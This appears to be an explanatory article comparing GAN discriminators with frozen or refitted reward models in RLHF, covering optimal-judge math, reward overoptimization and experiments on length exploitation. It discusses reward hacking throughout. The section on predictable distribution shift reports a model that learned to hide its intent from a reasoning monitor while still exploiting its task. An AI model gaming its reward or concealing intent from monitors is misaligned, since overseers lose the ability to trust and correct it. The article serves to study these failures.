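# What GAN training teaches about reward models: the balance between a judge and the model it trains

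## Training a model against a learned judge: GANs and reward models

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a pair of neural networks that train together. The generator produces samples, such as images, and the discriminator estimates whether a given sample came from real data or from the generator. The generator learns to produce samples that the discriminator classifies as real, while the discriminator keeps learning to tell those samples from real data.

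Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of fitting a language model to people's preferences, is similar to GAN training. People compare pairs of responses, and a reward model learns from their choices to score any response. The language model, called the policy, then trains to raise that score. In both methods, one model learns what counts as good output only through another network. "Judge" here means whatever does the scoring, whether a discriminator, a reward model or a language model used as a grader.

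In a GAN, the discriminator keeps training for as long as the generator does. In the usual form of RLHF, by contrast, developers train the reward model first, then freeze its weights while the policy trains against it. GAN researchers have years of experience keeping two learning networks in balance, and how much of it applies to reward models depends on how similar the two training procedures are in structure.

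### The GAN game

The generator G takes random noise z and returns a sample G(z). The discriminator D takes a sample x and returns D(x), a number between 0 and 1 that estimates the probability that x is real. Goodfellow (2016), in *NIPS 2016 Tutorial*, likens the generator to a counterfeiter and the discriminator to the police. In the simplest version of the game a single value function describes both sides:

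V(G, D) = E_data[log D(x)] + E_z[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

E is the average over real data in the first term and over generated samples in the second. Training the discriminator raises V, and training the generator lowers it.

For a fixed generator, the best possible discriminator follows from a line of calculus. Let p_data(x) be the probability of x in the real data and p_g(x) its probability under the generator. Each x contributes p_data(x) log D(x) + p_g(x) log(1 − D(x)) to V. Setting the derivative with respect to D(x) to zero gives

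D*(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_g(x))

The optimal discriminator therefore encodes the ratio of the two probabilities at every point, and Goodfellow treats estimating this ratio as the central technique of GANs. Substituting D* into V gives twice the Jensen-Shannon divergence between p_data and p_g, minus 2 log 2. This divergence measures how far apart two distributions are and is zero only when they are identical, so the generator does best when p_g = p_data. At that equilibrium, D* equals 1/2 everywhere because real and generated samples are equally likely at every point.

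Suppose that 80% of the real pictures show cats and 20% show dogs, while the generator produces half of each. The optimal discriminator gives cats a score of 0.62 and dogs 0.29, which pushes the generator toward cats. If the generator overshoots to 90% cats, the new optimal discriminator gives cats 0.47 and dogs 0.67, and the push reverses. Both score 0.5 only when the generator matches the real 80 to 20 split. If the discriminator stayed fixed at its first scores, the push would never reverse, and the generator could score highest by producing only cats.

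These results assume that both networks have enough capacity to represent the functions involved. The proof of convergence also assumes that each update changes the function directly. Real training changes the parameters of a neural network instead, and Goodfellow notes that the proof, which depends on convexity, then no longer applies. Little has changed since. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists alternating gradient steps, extra discriminator steps and regularization as practical methods, none of which solves the game exactly. The equilibrium is the goal of GAN training, but an actual run may end somewhere else.

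### Preference pairs and the reward model

RLHF starts from a language model that developers have already fine-tuned on good examples. As Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the standard pipeline, this model produces two responses to each prompt x, and a person marks the preferred one, y_w, over the other, y_l. The reward model r then has to account for these choices. Most work uses the Bradley-Terry model, which turns a difference in scores into a probability of winning:

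P(y_1 preferred to y_2) = σ(r(x, y_1) − r(x, y_2)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Two responses with equal scores are equally likely to win a comparison. A response that scores one point higher than the other has a 73% chance of winning, and a two-point lead raises that to 88%. Training minimizes the Bradley-Terry loss, the average of −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)) over the labelled pairs.

This is a classification loss, closely related to the one that trains a discriminator. But a discriminator's label records where a sample came from, while a preference label records which of two responses a person liked better, and often the same model wrote both. A discriminator output of 0.5 means the sample is judged equally likely to be real or generated. A reward score has no fixed meaning on its own, because the Bradley-Terry loss depends only on differences between scores for the same prompt. Adding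 ten points to the score of every response to a prompt would change neither the loss nor, as Rafailov and colleagues show, the optimal policy for that reward.

With the reward model trained, the policy π maximizes

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π || π_ref)

The reference model π_ref is normally the fine-tuned model the policy started from. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over the policy's own responses, of log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x), and it grows as the policy moves away from the reference. The weight β sets how strongly this divergence is penalized. Rafailov and colleagues say the penalty keeps the policy near the kind of responses on which the reward model is accurate. They say it also preserves variety, which helps prevent mode collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

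For a fixed reward this problem has an exact solution. Define

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) over all responses, so that the probabilities add up to one. Substituting this definition into the objective turns it, for each prompt, into β log Z(x) − β KL(π || π*). The policy has no influence on the first term. The second is at its best, zero, exactly when π = π*. The optimal policy is therefore the reference model with each response reweighted by the exponential of its reward.

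If the reference model gives three responses probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and their rewards are 0, 1 and 2, the optimal policy at β = 1 gives them probabilities of 28%, 38% and 34%. At β = 0.5 the probabilities are 7%, 27% and 66%, and at β = 0.1 the third response gets more than 99.9%. In practice, developers cannot compute Z(x) for a language model because it is a sum over every possible text, so they use reinforcement learning to approach the optimal policy. Rafailov and colleagues instead rearranged the formula to express the reward in terms of the policy, which let them train the policy directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model.

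The formula shows that an RLHF policy depends more on its judge than a GAN generator does at equilibrium. At that equilibrium, the generator matches the data and the discriminator scores all samples equally. The optimal RLHF policy still reflects the reward model's scores, including its errors. If the reward model overrates a response by one point, the probability of that response relative to the others rises by a factor of 2.7 at β = 1 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1.

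### Proxy reward and gold reward

The policy trains on a proxy reward, which stands in for the gold reward, a better measure of quality. Measuring the gap between the two is expensive when people provide the gold reward, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers. They generated 100,000 comparisons with it and trained smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They could then train a policy against a proxy and measure the policy's gold score at every stage.

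The gold score rose at first, then fell while the proxy score kept rising. This later stage is called overoptimization, which *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines as the regime in which increasing the proxy reward strictly decreases the true reward. Gao and colleagues give discriminators and reward models as examples of "static learned models" vulnerable to this problem. A reward model in ordinary RLHF is static, but a discriminator is static only once its training has stopped.

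Their results also qualify the case for the KL penalty. They set the penalty to zero in most runs. Where they varied it, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, and the penalty acted much like stopping the run early. They add that this finding may be sensitive to the training settings. The penalty limits how far the policy moves but does not correct the judge.

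### What the formal links equate

Three papers from 2016 connect GANs to reinforcement learning by proof or explicit construction. Each paper's claim is narrower than the summary often given in later discussions, that GANs and reinforcement learning are the same thing.

In actor-critic reinforcement learning, one network, the actor, chooses actions, and another, the critic, learns to predict the reward those actions will bring. *Connecting Generative Adversarial Networks and Actor-Critic Methods* (Pfau and Vinyals, 2016) constructs a decision problem in which the actor's action is to set every pixel of an image. The environment then randomly shows either that image or a real one, and gives a reward of 1 if the image is real and 0 if it is not. A critic that learns to predict this reward does the same job as a GAN's discriminator.

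A GAN is exactly equivalent to an actor-critic method with four modifications, in a problem where no action affects what comes next. The actor can't see the state of the environment, since otherwise it could copy the real image. The critic uses the GAN's cross-entropy loss instead of the usual squared error, and the gradients that reach the actor are scaled to match. The actor also skips its update whenever the environment shows a real image.

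In this construction, the actor cannot influence the reward, because a coin toss decides whether the image shown is real. Pfau and Vinyals point out that the true gradient of the reward is therefore always zero. The critic, learning only from examples, picks up features that go with real images. The actor moves toward those features, but its true reward does not change, and the critic soon scores the same features lower. Pfau and Vinyals use this to explain why GANs are adversarial, even though an actor and a critic normally have complementary aims. In RLHF, by contrast, better responses win more human comparisons, so the policy can make real progress against a fixed judge, as the first part of the gold curve in Gao and colleagues' experiments shows.

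The link in Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016), in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, runs through inverse reinforcement learning, which works backward from an expert's behavior to the cost that the expert seems to be minimizing. In the maximum-entropy version, the probability of a piece of behavior is proportional to exp(−c), where c is its cost. The paper proves that a certain kind of GAN is equivalent to guided cost learning, an existing algorithm for this problem. The proof requires a generator whose probability q for any sample can be computed. The discriminator has to use that number, taking the form

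D = (exp(−c)/Z) / (exp(−c)/Z + q)

so that only the cost c and the constant Z remain to be learned. The generator's loss must be the sum of the two losses in common use, E[log(1 − D)] and E[−log D].

Under those conditions, the discriminator's training signal for c is the same as in inverse reinforcement learning, and the generator's loss reduces to E[c] + E[log q] plus a constant. This loss is lowest when q is proportional to exp(−c), the same exponential form as the RLHF optimum. The match is exact for the policy's half of the problem, since substituting c = −r/β − log π_ref turns the generator's loss into the KL-penalized objective, up to sign and scale. Language models also meet the condition on q because they assign a computable probability to every text.

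The two procedures train the judge differently. Finn and colleagues' cost learns by comparing expert demonstrations with samples from the current generator, whereas a reward model learns from a fixed set of preference labels. An ordinary GAN discriminator outputs 1/2 for every sample at equilibrium, so a new generator trained against a frozen copy would learn nothing. In Finn and colleagues' version, the optimal cost satisfies exp(−c)/Z = p_data regardless of the generator, so a new generator trained against that frozen cost could still recover the data distribution. A learned judge can therefore be worth keeping after training, provided that its score describes the target and not merely the current difference between the target and the generator.

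*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) considers a learner that imitates an expert from recordings, without access to a reward. One established approach infers a cost from the recordings and then runs reinforcement learning on that cost. The paper proves that these two steps together amount to matching the expert's occupancy measure, which is how often the expert takes each action in each situation. The proof allows every possible cost function, subject to a convex penalty on costs, and assumes finite sets of situations and actions. The choice of penalty determines how the method measures a mismatch with the expert, and one choice yields the GAN discriminator's loss and, with it, the Jensen-Shannon divergence.

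The resulting algorithm alternates a gradient step for the discriminator with a limited step for the policy. On nine simulated control tasks, it nearly always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance. On the hardest, a walking humanoid, it equalled the expert at every dataset size tested, while directly copying the expert's actions never passed 60%. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026), a recent restatement, still assumes an unrestricted class of costs when it swaps the order of maximizing over costs and minimizing over policies, and neural networks of finite size do not satisfy that assumption exactly.

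In these three constructions, the judge trains alongside the model it scores, using real data, demonstrations or environment rewards. None of them covers a judge that is trained once on preference pairs and then frozen. They support treating a policy as a kind of generator, but they don't show whether a frozen reward model behaves like a discriminator.

### Two differences from ordinary reinforcement learning

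Goodfellow's tutorial describes the generator as learning by "a strange kind of reinforcement learning". The generator acts by producing a sample, and it receives a reward that depends on the discriminator's output. It never uses the real data directly. He lists two differences from traditional reinforcement learning. The generator has access to the gradient of its reward as well as the reward itself, so each update reflects how a small change to the sample would change the reward. The reward function also changes over time, because the discriminator learns in response to the generator.

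A language model in RLHF has neither feature. Rafailov and colleagues note that the objective is not differentiable because text consists of discrete tokens, so developers use reinforcement learning. The policy gets a number for each response it has tried and no direct indication of which nearby response would have scored higher. Its reward function also does not change. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) defines the policy's optimization problem with both the reward model and the reference model held fixed. By Goodfellow's two criteria, the policy is an ordinary reinforcement learner whose reward comes from a neural network.

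A GAN generator can stall when the discriminator becomes so accurate that its gradient vanishes. Applying this finding to reward models calls for care, because a policy that receives no gradient from its reward model cannot stall in quite the same way.

### Four meanings of capacity

People who give advice about balancing a judge against the model it trains usually talk about a "stronger" judge or one with more capacity. They could mean a judge with more parameters, more training updates, more training data, or more compute spent on each judgment. The comparison between a frozen reward model and a working discriminator is different on each of these measures.

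| Meaning of capacity | Discriminator during GAN training | Reward model after freezing |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Fixed in number, changing in value | Fixed in number and value |
| Updates | Increase throughout training | Stopped |
| Training data | Gains new generated samples throughout | A closed set of comparisons |
| Compute per judgment | Usually one pass through the network | One pass for a model that outputs a single score; adjustable for a judge that reasons in text |

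Gao and colleagues varied some of these kinds of capacity separately, and their findings show that a result about one can't be assumed to hold for another. With the policy and dataset fixed, larger proxy reward models led to better gold scores. With reward model size fixed, more comparisons helped, although below about 2,000 comparisons reward models of every size did little better than chance. To separate the effect of more updates from that of more data, they compared four passes over one dataset with a single pass. The extra updates made no difference to the gold score, but a single pass over four times as much data led to a substantially better one.

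Freezing the judge fixes the first three, but compute per judgment can still vary. A language model used as a grader can write a longer analysis before it settles on a score, or grade the same response several times and average the results. A standard reward model can't do this because it reads the response once and outputs a number. In a GAN, the judge keeps receiving updates and new data throughout the run, and the new data come from the generator's current outputs. Developers can give a reward model the same kind of data only by retraining it on the current policy's outputs.

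People disagree about what carries over from GAN training when only the policy learns. Some see a frozen reward model as a discriminator that stopped learning, so they expect overoptimization and consider refitting the reward model the natural remedy. Critics find the comparison misleading because a reward model learns what people prefer and is not trained to tell the policy's outputs from real data. Others expect that a strong enough judge, through size, data or compute per judgment, can stay frozen and still give the policy a sound target.

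## The view that a frozen reward model is a discriminator that stopped learning

People who hold this view argue that any learned judge is reliable only for outputs that resemble the finite set of examples it learned from. As a policy trains against the judge, the policy's outputs come to resemble those examples less. On this view, a GAN discriminator avoids the problem only because its examples change along with the generator, and refitting would let a reward model avoid it in the same way.

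### Why the policy leaves the judge's data behind

In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) survey how models raise a proxy reward without doing what developers want. They argue that strong optimization pushes the policy toward outputs that were rare in the judge's training data, and that superficial features dominate the score for those outputs. They call this a "predictable distribution shift" because the policy's outputs keep changing while the judge's dataset stays the same.

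A calculation shows how optimization can magnify errors caused by gaps in that dataset. Suppose one in 10,000 responses from the reference model has some odd feature, and the reward model overrates those responses by three points while scoring all others equally. The labelled comparisons would contain so few of them that the error would hardly affect the reward model's measured accuracy. But by the formula for the optimal policy, they would make up 0.2% of the policy's output at β = 1, 69% at β = 0.3 and 99.7% at β = 0.2. At β = 0.2, almost every response in a fresh batch from the policy would be overrated, and new labels on that batch would expose the error.

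Wang and colleagues call the remedy evaluator–policy co-evolution, which means updating the judge along with the policy. Their examples include repeated rounds of preference labelling and "self-rewarding" systems, in which one model both writes and judges responses. They do not claim that updating is enough, because a policy adapts to a repaired judge just as it did to the original. In one experiment they cite, researchers added a monitor of the model's written reasoning to the training reward, and the model learned to hide its intent in that reasoning while it kept exploiting the task. If the judge and the policy adapt only to each other, with no outside information about quality, both can settle on the same shortcuts.

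### What a discriminator's score measures

A frozen discriminator goes out of date partly because of gaps in its training data, and partly because its best score depends on the samples it trained against. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues, 2026) proves this dependence for distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher model. The discriminator trains with the Bradley-Terry loss to score the teacher's response to a prompt above the student's.

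Let τ(y) be the probability that the teacher gives response y, and q(y) the probability of y among the student responses in the judge's training data. Two responses i and j, with a score difference d = r(i) − r(j), contribute this much to the average loss:

τ(i) q(j) log(1 + e^(−d)) + τ(j) q(i) log(1 + e^d)

Setting the derivative with respect to d to zero gives e^d = τ(i) q(j) / (τ(j) q(i)). One scoring rule meets this condition for every pair at once:

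r(y) = log(τ(y) / q(y)) + c

Here c is the same for every response to the prompt. The proof assumes a judge that can represent any function.

Suppose the teacher gives answer A 80% of the time and answer B 20% of the time, while the student does the reverse. The best judge scores A above B by log 16, or 2.77 points. As in the earlier cats and dogs example, refitting the judge would shrink this gap as the student improved, and would reverse it if the student began giving A more than 80% of the time. A frozen judge would keep scoring A 2.77 points above B.

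A KL penalty can still stop a student that trains against the frozen judge, but only one value of β stops it at the teacher's distribution. If the reference model π_ref is the student whose answers the judge was trained on, substituting the judge's score into the formula for the optimal policy gives probabilities proportional to π_ref(y) (τ(y)/π_ref(y))^(1/β), where τ is the teacher's distribution. At β = 1 this equals τ, but at β = 0.5 the student gives answer A 98.5% of the time.

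This result concerns judges that learn where a response came from. An ordinary reward model learns which response people prefer, and under the Bradley-Terry model its best score for a response does not depend on how often the policy produces that response. The reward model can still fail on responses its training data did not cover, but it does not go out of date merely because the policy has improved.

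### A judge with 44 terms

In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal (2026) trained the same policy against a frozen judge and a refitted one. Their method, Projected Alignment Reward Estimated from Demonstrations (PARED), learns a reward from examples of good responses, without new preference labels. In the main experiment, GPT-5.1 wrote 4,000 examples, half for adults and half for children. The policy was Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a language model with 3 billion parameters.

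The judge receives eight numbers describing a response, not the text itself. They are a helpfulness score, a harmlessness score, the proportions of five topics, and the length in tokens divided by 2,048. These numbers, their squares, and the product of every pair make 44 terms, and a logistic regression learns a weight for each. Its output D estimates the probability that a response is a demonstration rather than the policy's own output. The policy's reward is log D. The same policy serves both audiences, and each audience has its own judge.

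For the frozen runs, Wiliński and colleagues fitted the judge once, before reinforcement learning began. For the others, after a short warm-up, they refitted it on each new batch of policy responses. Each refit gave half the weight to the initial data and half to policy responses from the last 30 steps with their matching demonstrations. Training lasted 1,250 steps with a KL weight of 0.01.

The two schedules differed most when the policy had already gone through supervised fine-tuning on the demonstrations. With the frozen judge, mean response length rose from 574 to 1,480 tokens, although the demonstrations averaged 532. The judge's weights help explain the rise, because the terms for length and its square were positive for both audiences. Through these two terms alone, that increase in length multiplies the odds that the judge classes a response as a demonstration by about 11 for adults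 and 8 for children. Other terms combine length with helpfulness, harmlessness and topic, so the full effect varies between responses.

Wiliński and colleagues also tracked the judge's AUC on held-out data, the probability that a random demonstration scores higher than a random policy response. A judge that cannot tell the two apart has an AUC of 0.5. With the frozen judge, AUC fell to 0.076, so the policy's responses outscored the demonstrations in about 92% of pairs. With refitting, AUC stayed near 0.54 and mean length ended at 648 tokens.

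To measure quality, they had another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, compare each policy's responses with those of the original Qwen model on 400 held-out prompts per audience. It judged every pair in both orders, and any disagreement between the two verdicts counted as a tie. These are the win rates without ties:

| Judge's features | Policy at the start | Frozen judge | Refitted judge |
|---|---|---|---|
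| All eight | Original model | 67.0% | 72.1% |
| All eight | Fine-tuned on demonstrations | 58.1% | 85.8% |
| Seven, without length | Original model | 83.2% | 84.6% |
| Seven, without length | Fine-tuned on demonstrations | 83.7% | 84.6% |

The eight-feature and seven-feature results come from separate rounds of evaluation, so the safe comparisons are between the two schedules within a row.

Fine-tuning alone gave the policy a win rate of 79.0%. Reinforcement learning against the frozen eight-feature judge lowered that rate, while training against the refitted judge raised it. When Gemini compared the two resulting policies directly, the one trained with refitting won 84.2% of the time.

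Without the length feature, the gap between the schedules nearly vanished. Refitting helped where the judge rewarded something the policy could easily exploit, and made little difference otherwise. A developer who knows which feature the policy exploits can remove it and keep the judge frozen. This is harder with an ordinary reward model, which scores the whole text and has no list of named features to inspect. The case for refitting is strongest when nobody knows in advance what the policy will exploit.

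The failure also depended on the starting point. When the policy started from the original model, response length did not grow out of control even with the frozen eight-feature judge. A direct comparison between the two schedules was inconclusive, with refitting ahead at 53.4%. The difference between the initial judges may explain this. The original model's responses differed clearly from the demonstrations, with a starting AUC of 0.83. After fine-tuning, the starting AUC was only 0.52, so the judge had almost no real difference to detect, and its weights may have reflected chance differences in the data. If so, the 58.1% result is partly due to fitting the judge on two nearly identical sets of responses, as well as to leaving it frozen.

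The PARED judge has very few weights, but its helpfulness and harmlessness scores came from Gemma 3 27B, a model about nine times the size of the policy. Gemma stayed fixed in every run, and refitting changed only how the judge combined the eight features.

Wiliński and colleagues also trained policies directly on the average of Gemma's two scores, with no discriminator. When training started from the fine-tuned Qwen model, this fixed reward gave a win rate of 73.8%, lower than fine-tuning alone. But a refitted judge did not always beat the large fixed evaluator. With Gemma 3 4B as the policy, the fixed reward reached 75.9% and PARED with refitting only 61.8%.

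PARED's judge was also worse at identifying good responses than its AUC suggests. In a separate test, Wiliński and colleagues fitted it to distinguish demonstrations from responses by another model, GPT-OSS-20B, and obtained AUCs of 0.83 for adults and 0.91 for children. When they then used it to pick the best of 16 responses by that model, its choice beat a random alternative only 58.2% of the time. They suggest that the 16 responses were too similar for selection to help much. Still, distinguishing demonstrations from a model's responses is a different task from ranking those responses.

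The evidence on quality is also limited because all the win rates rely on one language model's judgments, which may partly reflect a bias toward certain styles. The reported uncertainty covers variation between prompts but not between training runs. In the most successful run, the policy's win rate rose even though its responses moved further from the demonstrations when measured across all eight features together, so closer imitation on these features does not explain the improvement.

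### Judges that read the whole response

*Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2025) compared frozen and continually trained judges that were themselves language models. In its method, generative adversarial distillation, the student is the generator and GPT-5-Chat is the teacher. The discriminator starts as a copy of the student with an extra layer that outputs a single score. The two models keep training together, the discriminator to score the teacher's responses above the student's, and the student to raise the scores of its own responses.

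For the frozen version, Ye and colleagues first fine-tuned the student on the teacher's responses for one epoch (one pass through the data). They trained the discriminator for two epochs while the student stayed fixed, then froze the discriminator and began reinforcement learning. After about 300 steps, the student was producing responses of up to 1,300 tokens. Ye and colleagues didn't see this failure over thousands of steps when the two models trained together.

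This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of freezing the judge, because the two discriminators also had different warm-ups. The frozen one trained for two epochs against a fixed student before reinforcement learning began, while the other trained for one warm-up epoch alongside a student that was also learning. A cleaner test would give both discriminators the same warm-up and then stop updating one of them. The KL weight was also only 0.001, so the penalty probably did little to restrain either student.

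The evidence that the frozen run failed is the length of its responses, and Ye and colleagues give no quality scores for it. Responses also grew longer than the teacher's under joint training. On the main test set, the largest student averaged 439 tokens, compared with 329 for the teacher and 322 for the same student before distillation. Ye and colleagues selected checkpoints partly by whether their response length was acceptable, so these averages may understate how much length grew during training. The student still matched its teacher on quality, scoring 52.1 against 51.7 with GPT-4o as the grader.

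Training the discriminator only on the student's newest responses can cause a different problem. If the student stops inventing answers and starts refusing to answer, the discriminator gets little further training on invented answers, though the student may still be able to produce them later. GAN researchers had already used stores of older samples to stabilize image generation. In the same method, Ma and colleagues tried to fix the problem by keeping a pool of 4,096 recent comparisons, covering about 16 training steps, and drawing half of each discriminator batch from it. The student still trained only on its current responses.

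Suppose the pool in the earlier example contains equal numbers of answers A and B. Drawing half the student samples from it reduces the judge's preference for A from 2.77 points to 2.01. The pooled score is slightly out of date by design, but Ma and colleagues prove that it is more accurate if the reduction in random error outweighs the bias from the older samples.

They tested the pool with two student models and three pairs of training runs for each, keeping the amount of discriminator training equal. Average quality scores rose by 1.0 to 2.0 points, depending on the student and the grader, on a scale where 50 means parity with a reference answer. In one pair of runs, the discriminator's accuracy fell below chance once with the pool, compared with six times without it. Refitting a judge on the policy's recent past outputs as well as its current ones can therefore help.

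A frozen judge can also help a policy without causing visible overoptimization. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Adversarial Reasoner*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with a 1.5-billion-parameter discriminator as part of the reward. The discriminator reads each solution in short slices and marks each slice as sound or unsound. The policy earns one point for a correct final answer, plus the fraction of slices marked sound. Liu and colleagues tested it on two years of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME):

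| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 54.0% | 38.0% |
| Final-answer reward only | 56.3% | 40.7% |
| Final-answer reward and frozen discriminator | 58.6% | 42.0% |
| Final-answer reward and jointly trained discriminator | 61.3% | 44.3% |

Training with the frozen discriminator gave higher scores than the final-answer reward alone, and joint training added another 2.7 and 2.3 points on the two years' tests. Each test has 30 problems, so the extra gain is less than one problem per attempt at the test.

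The jointly trained discriminator also had information that the frozen one lacked. Before freezing, the discriminator had learned only from another language model's verdicts on whether slices were sound. During joint training, it also learned to tell reference solutions from the policy's and was rewarded when its marks matched the correctness of the final answer. Joint training scored 59.4% on the 2024 test with only the final-answer signal and 60.2% with only the reference solutions. Some of the gain may therefore come from better supervision rather than from keeping up with the policy. Training a discriminator on both signals before freezing it would help separate the two explanations.

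The final-answer reward also limited the damage that a frozen judge could do. A policy that wrote plausible but unsound steps would lose a point whenever they led to a wrong answer. In the PARED and distillation experiments, the policy's whole reward came from the judge, apart from the KL penalty, and response length grew out of control in both when the judge was frozen.

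## The view that the comparison misleads

Leo Gao, first author of the overoptimization experiments described earlier, questioned the comparison with GANs in an online debate about training one model to supervise another. The independent writer gwern had doubted that collapse is still a problem in GANs when the networks and datasets are large enough, and another participant had raised overoptimization as a related danger. Gao replied that the reward models in his experiments learned only from samples of the original policy, whereas a discriminator constantly receives new data. He added that mode collapse in GANs, gwern's main subject, seemed largely unrelated to overoptimization.

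Gao's first point gives the comparison some support, because he expected repeated rounds of reward model training, which are closer to GAN training, to reduce overoptimization. His second point needs separate tests, partly because people use the term "mode collapse" loosely. gwern's essay *Mode Collapse*, for instance, applies it to instruction-tuned language models whose outputs start to sound the same.

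gwern makes the argument about scale at length in *GANs Didn't Fail, They Were Abandoned*. BigGAN, an image generator from 2018, became far more stable when its developers moved from ImageNet to a dataset about 300 times as large. In 2020 Tensorfork, an informal group that included gwern, trained BigGAN on about 110 million mixed images and saw no instability either. That second run is weaker evidence, because a software bug held back image quality and training ended far from convergence. If gwern is right, some standard GAN advice corrects for small models and small datasets, and may not hold even for large GANs.

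The main case against the comparison doesn't depend on scale. It rests on differences in how the two kinds of training work.

### What the scores mean when training succeeds

A discriminator's optimal score for an output depends on how often the generator produces it, while a reward model's score does not. Their scores can therefore agree completely at the start of training and diverge as it continues.

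Suppose 80% of the real answers to a question are of type A and 20% are of type B, and people comparing the two types prefer A 80% of the time. The model in training starts out giving each type half the time. The table shows how much higher the best possible judge of each kind scores A than B, measured in log-odds for the discriminator and reward for the reward model.

| Share of A in the model's outputs | A's lead with a refitted discriminator | A's lead with a reward model |
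|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| 80% | 0 | 1.39 |
| 95% | −1.56 | 1.39 |

When a discriminator scores everything alike, the generator may have matched the data, but a reward model that does the same gives the policy no guidance. Developers can also keep using a good reward model after training, to choose among several responses or to train another policy.

Discriminators seem to judge new material poorly even before they reach equilibrium. The discussion *GAN Discriminators Don't Generalize* describes trained discriminators that did no better than chance on held-out ImageNet images, which suggests that they had memorized their training images.

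People who favor the comparison can answer that the constant lead of 1.39 applies to an ideal reward model. A real one learns from a limited range of responses and may rank responses outside that range incorrectly.

### The cost of a label

In Goodfellow's description, each discriminator update uses one batch from the dataset, with every example labelled 1, and one from the generator, with every example labelled 0. Nobody has to look at the samples to label them, but a preference label requires a person or another model to read two responses and choose one.

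This limits how closely RLHF can follow a GAN's schedule. Refitting a reward model on 256 new comparisons at each of 1,000 policy updates would require 256,000 labels. Gao and colleagues used a model to generate 100,000 labels for their experiments. The usual compromise is iterative RLHF, which *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) describes as periodically retraining the reward model on new preference data from the current policy.

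Developers can keep a judge up to date with less human labelling. The PARED and distillation experiments treated demonstrations or a teacher's responses as the real data, so, as in a GAN, no one had to label the responses. However, a judge trained this way may learn to recognize the source of a response instead of its quality. Developers can also have a language model label new pairs. That saves people's time, but if the labelling model stays fixed, refitting the reward model will not remove the labelling model's errors.

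### Whether the data set a ceiling

A GAN generator does best by matching its data, including the flaws. Suppose that 10% of the real answers contain a mistake and that the generator has stopped making mistakes. The optimal discriminator would score correct answers at 0.9/(0.9 + 1), or 0.47, and mistaken ones at 0.1/(0.1 + 0), or 1. Further training would push the generator back toward making mistakes.

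A preference score has no such ceiling. If people choose the correct answer over a mistaken one in 90% of comparisons, the best reward model scores the correct answer 2.2 points higher. A policy that starts out making mistakes 10% of the time would, after training, make them 1.2% of the time at β = 1 and 0.14% of the time at β = 0.5. This is a strong reason to train on preferences if a developer wants a model to surpass its demonstrations.

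The drawback is that a reward model has to extrapolate when it scores responses better than any it has seen. It can give a very high score to a response that is better, but also to one that it overrates. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold score rose and later fell, which shows that a policy can learn both kinds of response from the same reward model. In a GAN, the real examples that limit how good the generator can get also help to correct it. If the generator starts to pad its answers well beyond the length of the real ones, an updated discriminator can learn to score the padded answers lower.

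### Where training starts

A GAN's generator starts from random weights, so its first samples look nothing like the real data, and training moves them closer to it. An RLHF policy starts as a capable language model whose first responses resemble those the reward model learned from, and training moves them away from that data. The reward model is therefore likely to be most reliable at the beginning of the run.

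Stopping early therefore leaves a GAN's generator unfinished, but a policy is still a working language model at that point and may be better than one trained for longer. The KL penalty reinforces this advantage by keeping the policy near its starting point.

But a GAN can start from a trained generator. gwern's essay mentions an unused plan to resume training from DeepMind's released BigGAN generator, freezing it for an epoch while a new discriminator caught up. The distillation and PARED experiments also trained capable language models against judges that kept learning. In both sets of experiments, the penalty did not stop response length from growing out of control when the judge was frozen.

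### One learner and a fixed objective

Goodfellow calls GAN training a game rather than an optimization problem, because each network's loss depends on the other's parameters, which it cannot change. Finding the equilibrium of such a game is harder than minimizing a single function. RLHF with a frozen reward model, however, is an optimization problem. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) makes the general point that a learner can treat another player as part of its environment when that player is frozen, but not when both are learning.

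One of his examples shows what changes. For illustration, let x measure how far a policy overuses some feature, such as length, and y how strongly the judge rewards it. The policy's updates raise the product xy and the judge's updates lower it, so the two are in balance when both are zero. At each step, x increases by 0.1y while y decreases by 0.1x. When both start at 0.5, the pair circles the balance point and drifts outward, and its distance from that point grows from 0.71 to 0.91 after fifty steps.

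Freezing y at 0.5 ends the circling, but x then rises by 0.05 at every step and reaches 3.0 after fifty steps. Subtracting a penalty of ½(x − 0.5)² from the policy's objective would stop x at 1, still twice its starting distance from zero. A fixed objective makes training steadier, but the policy can exploit any error in the judge for the whole run.

Two learners can also settle when neither is frozen. Garrido-Merchán repeats the calculation with an update for x that accounts for how y will respond at the next step, and the distance shrinks from 0.71 to 0.50 over fifty steps. So cycling is a weaker argument for freezing the judge than it first appears, at least in a game this simple.

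### Leaders and followers

A Stackelberg game is one in which a leader commits to a choice and a follower responds to it. If the leader chooses a, and b*(a) is the follower's best response, the leader's task is to maximize

u(a, b*(a))

where u is the leader's payoff. Ordinary RLHF has this order of moves. In Garrido-Merchán's account, the leader is the designer who chooses the reward model and the KL weight, and the follower is the policy's training procedure. Exploiting an error in the reward model is then simply the follower's best response, much as a contractor might profit from a badly written contract.

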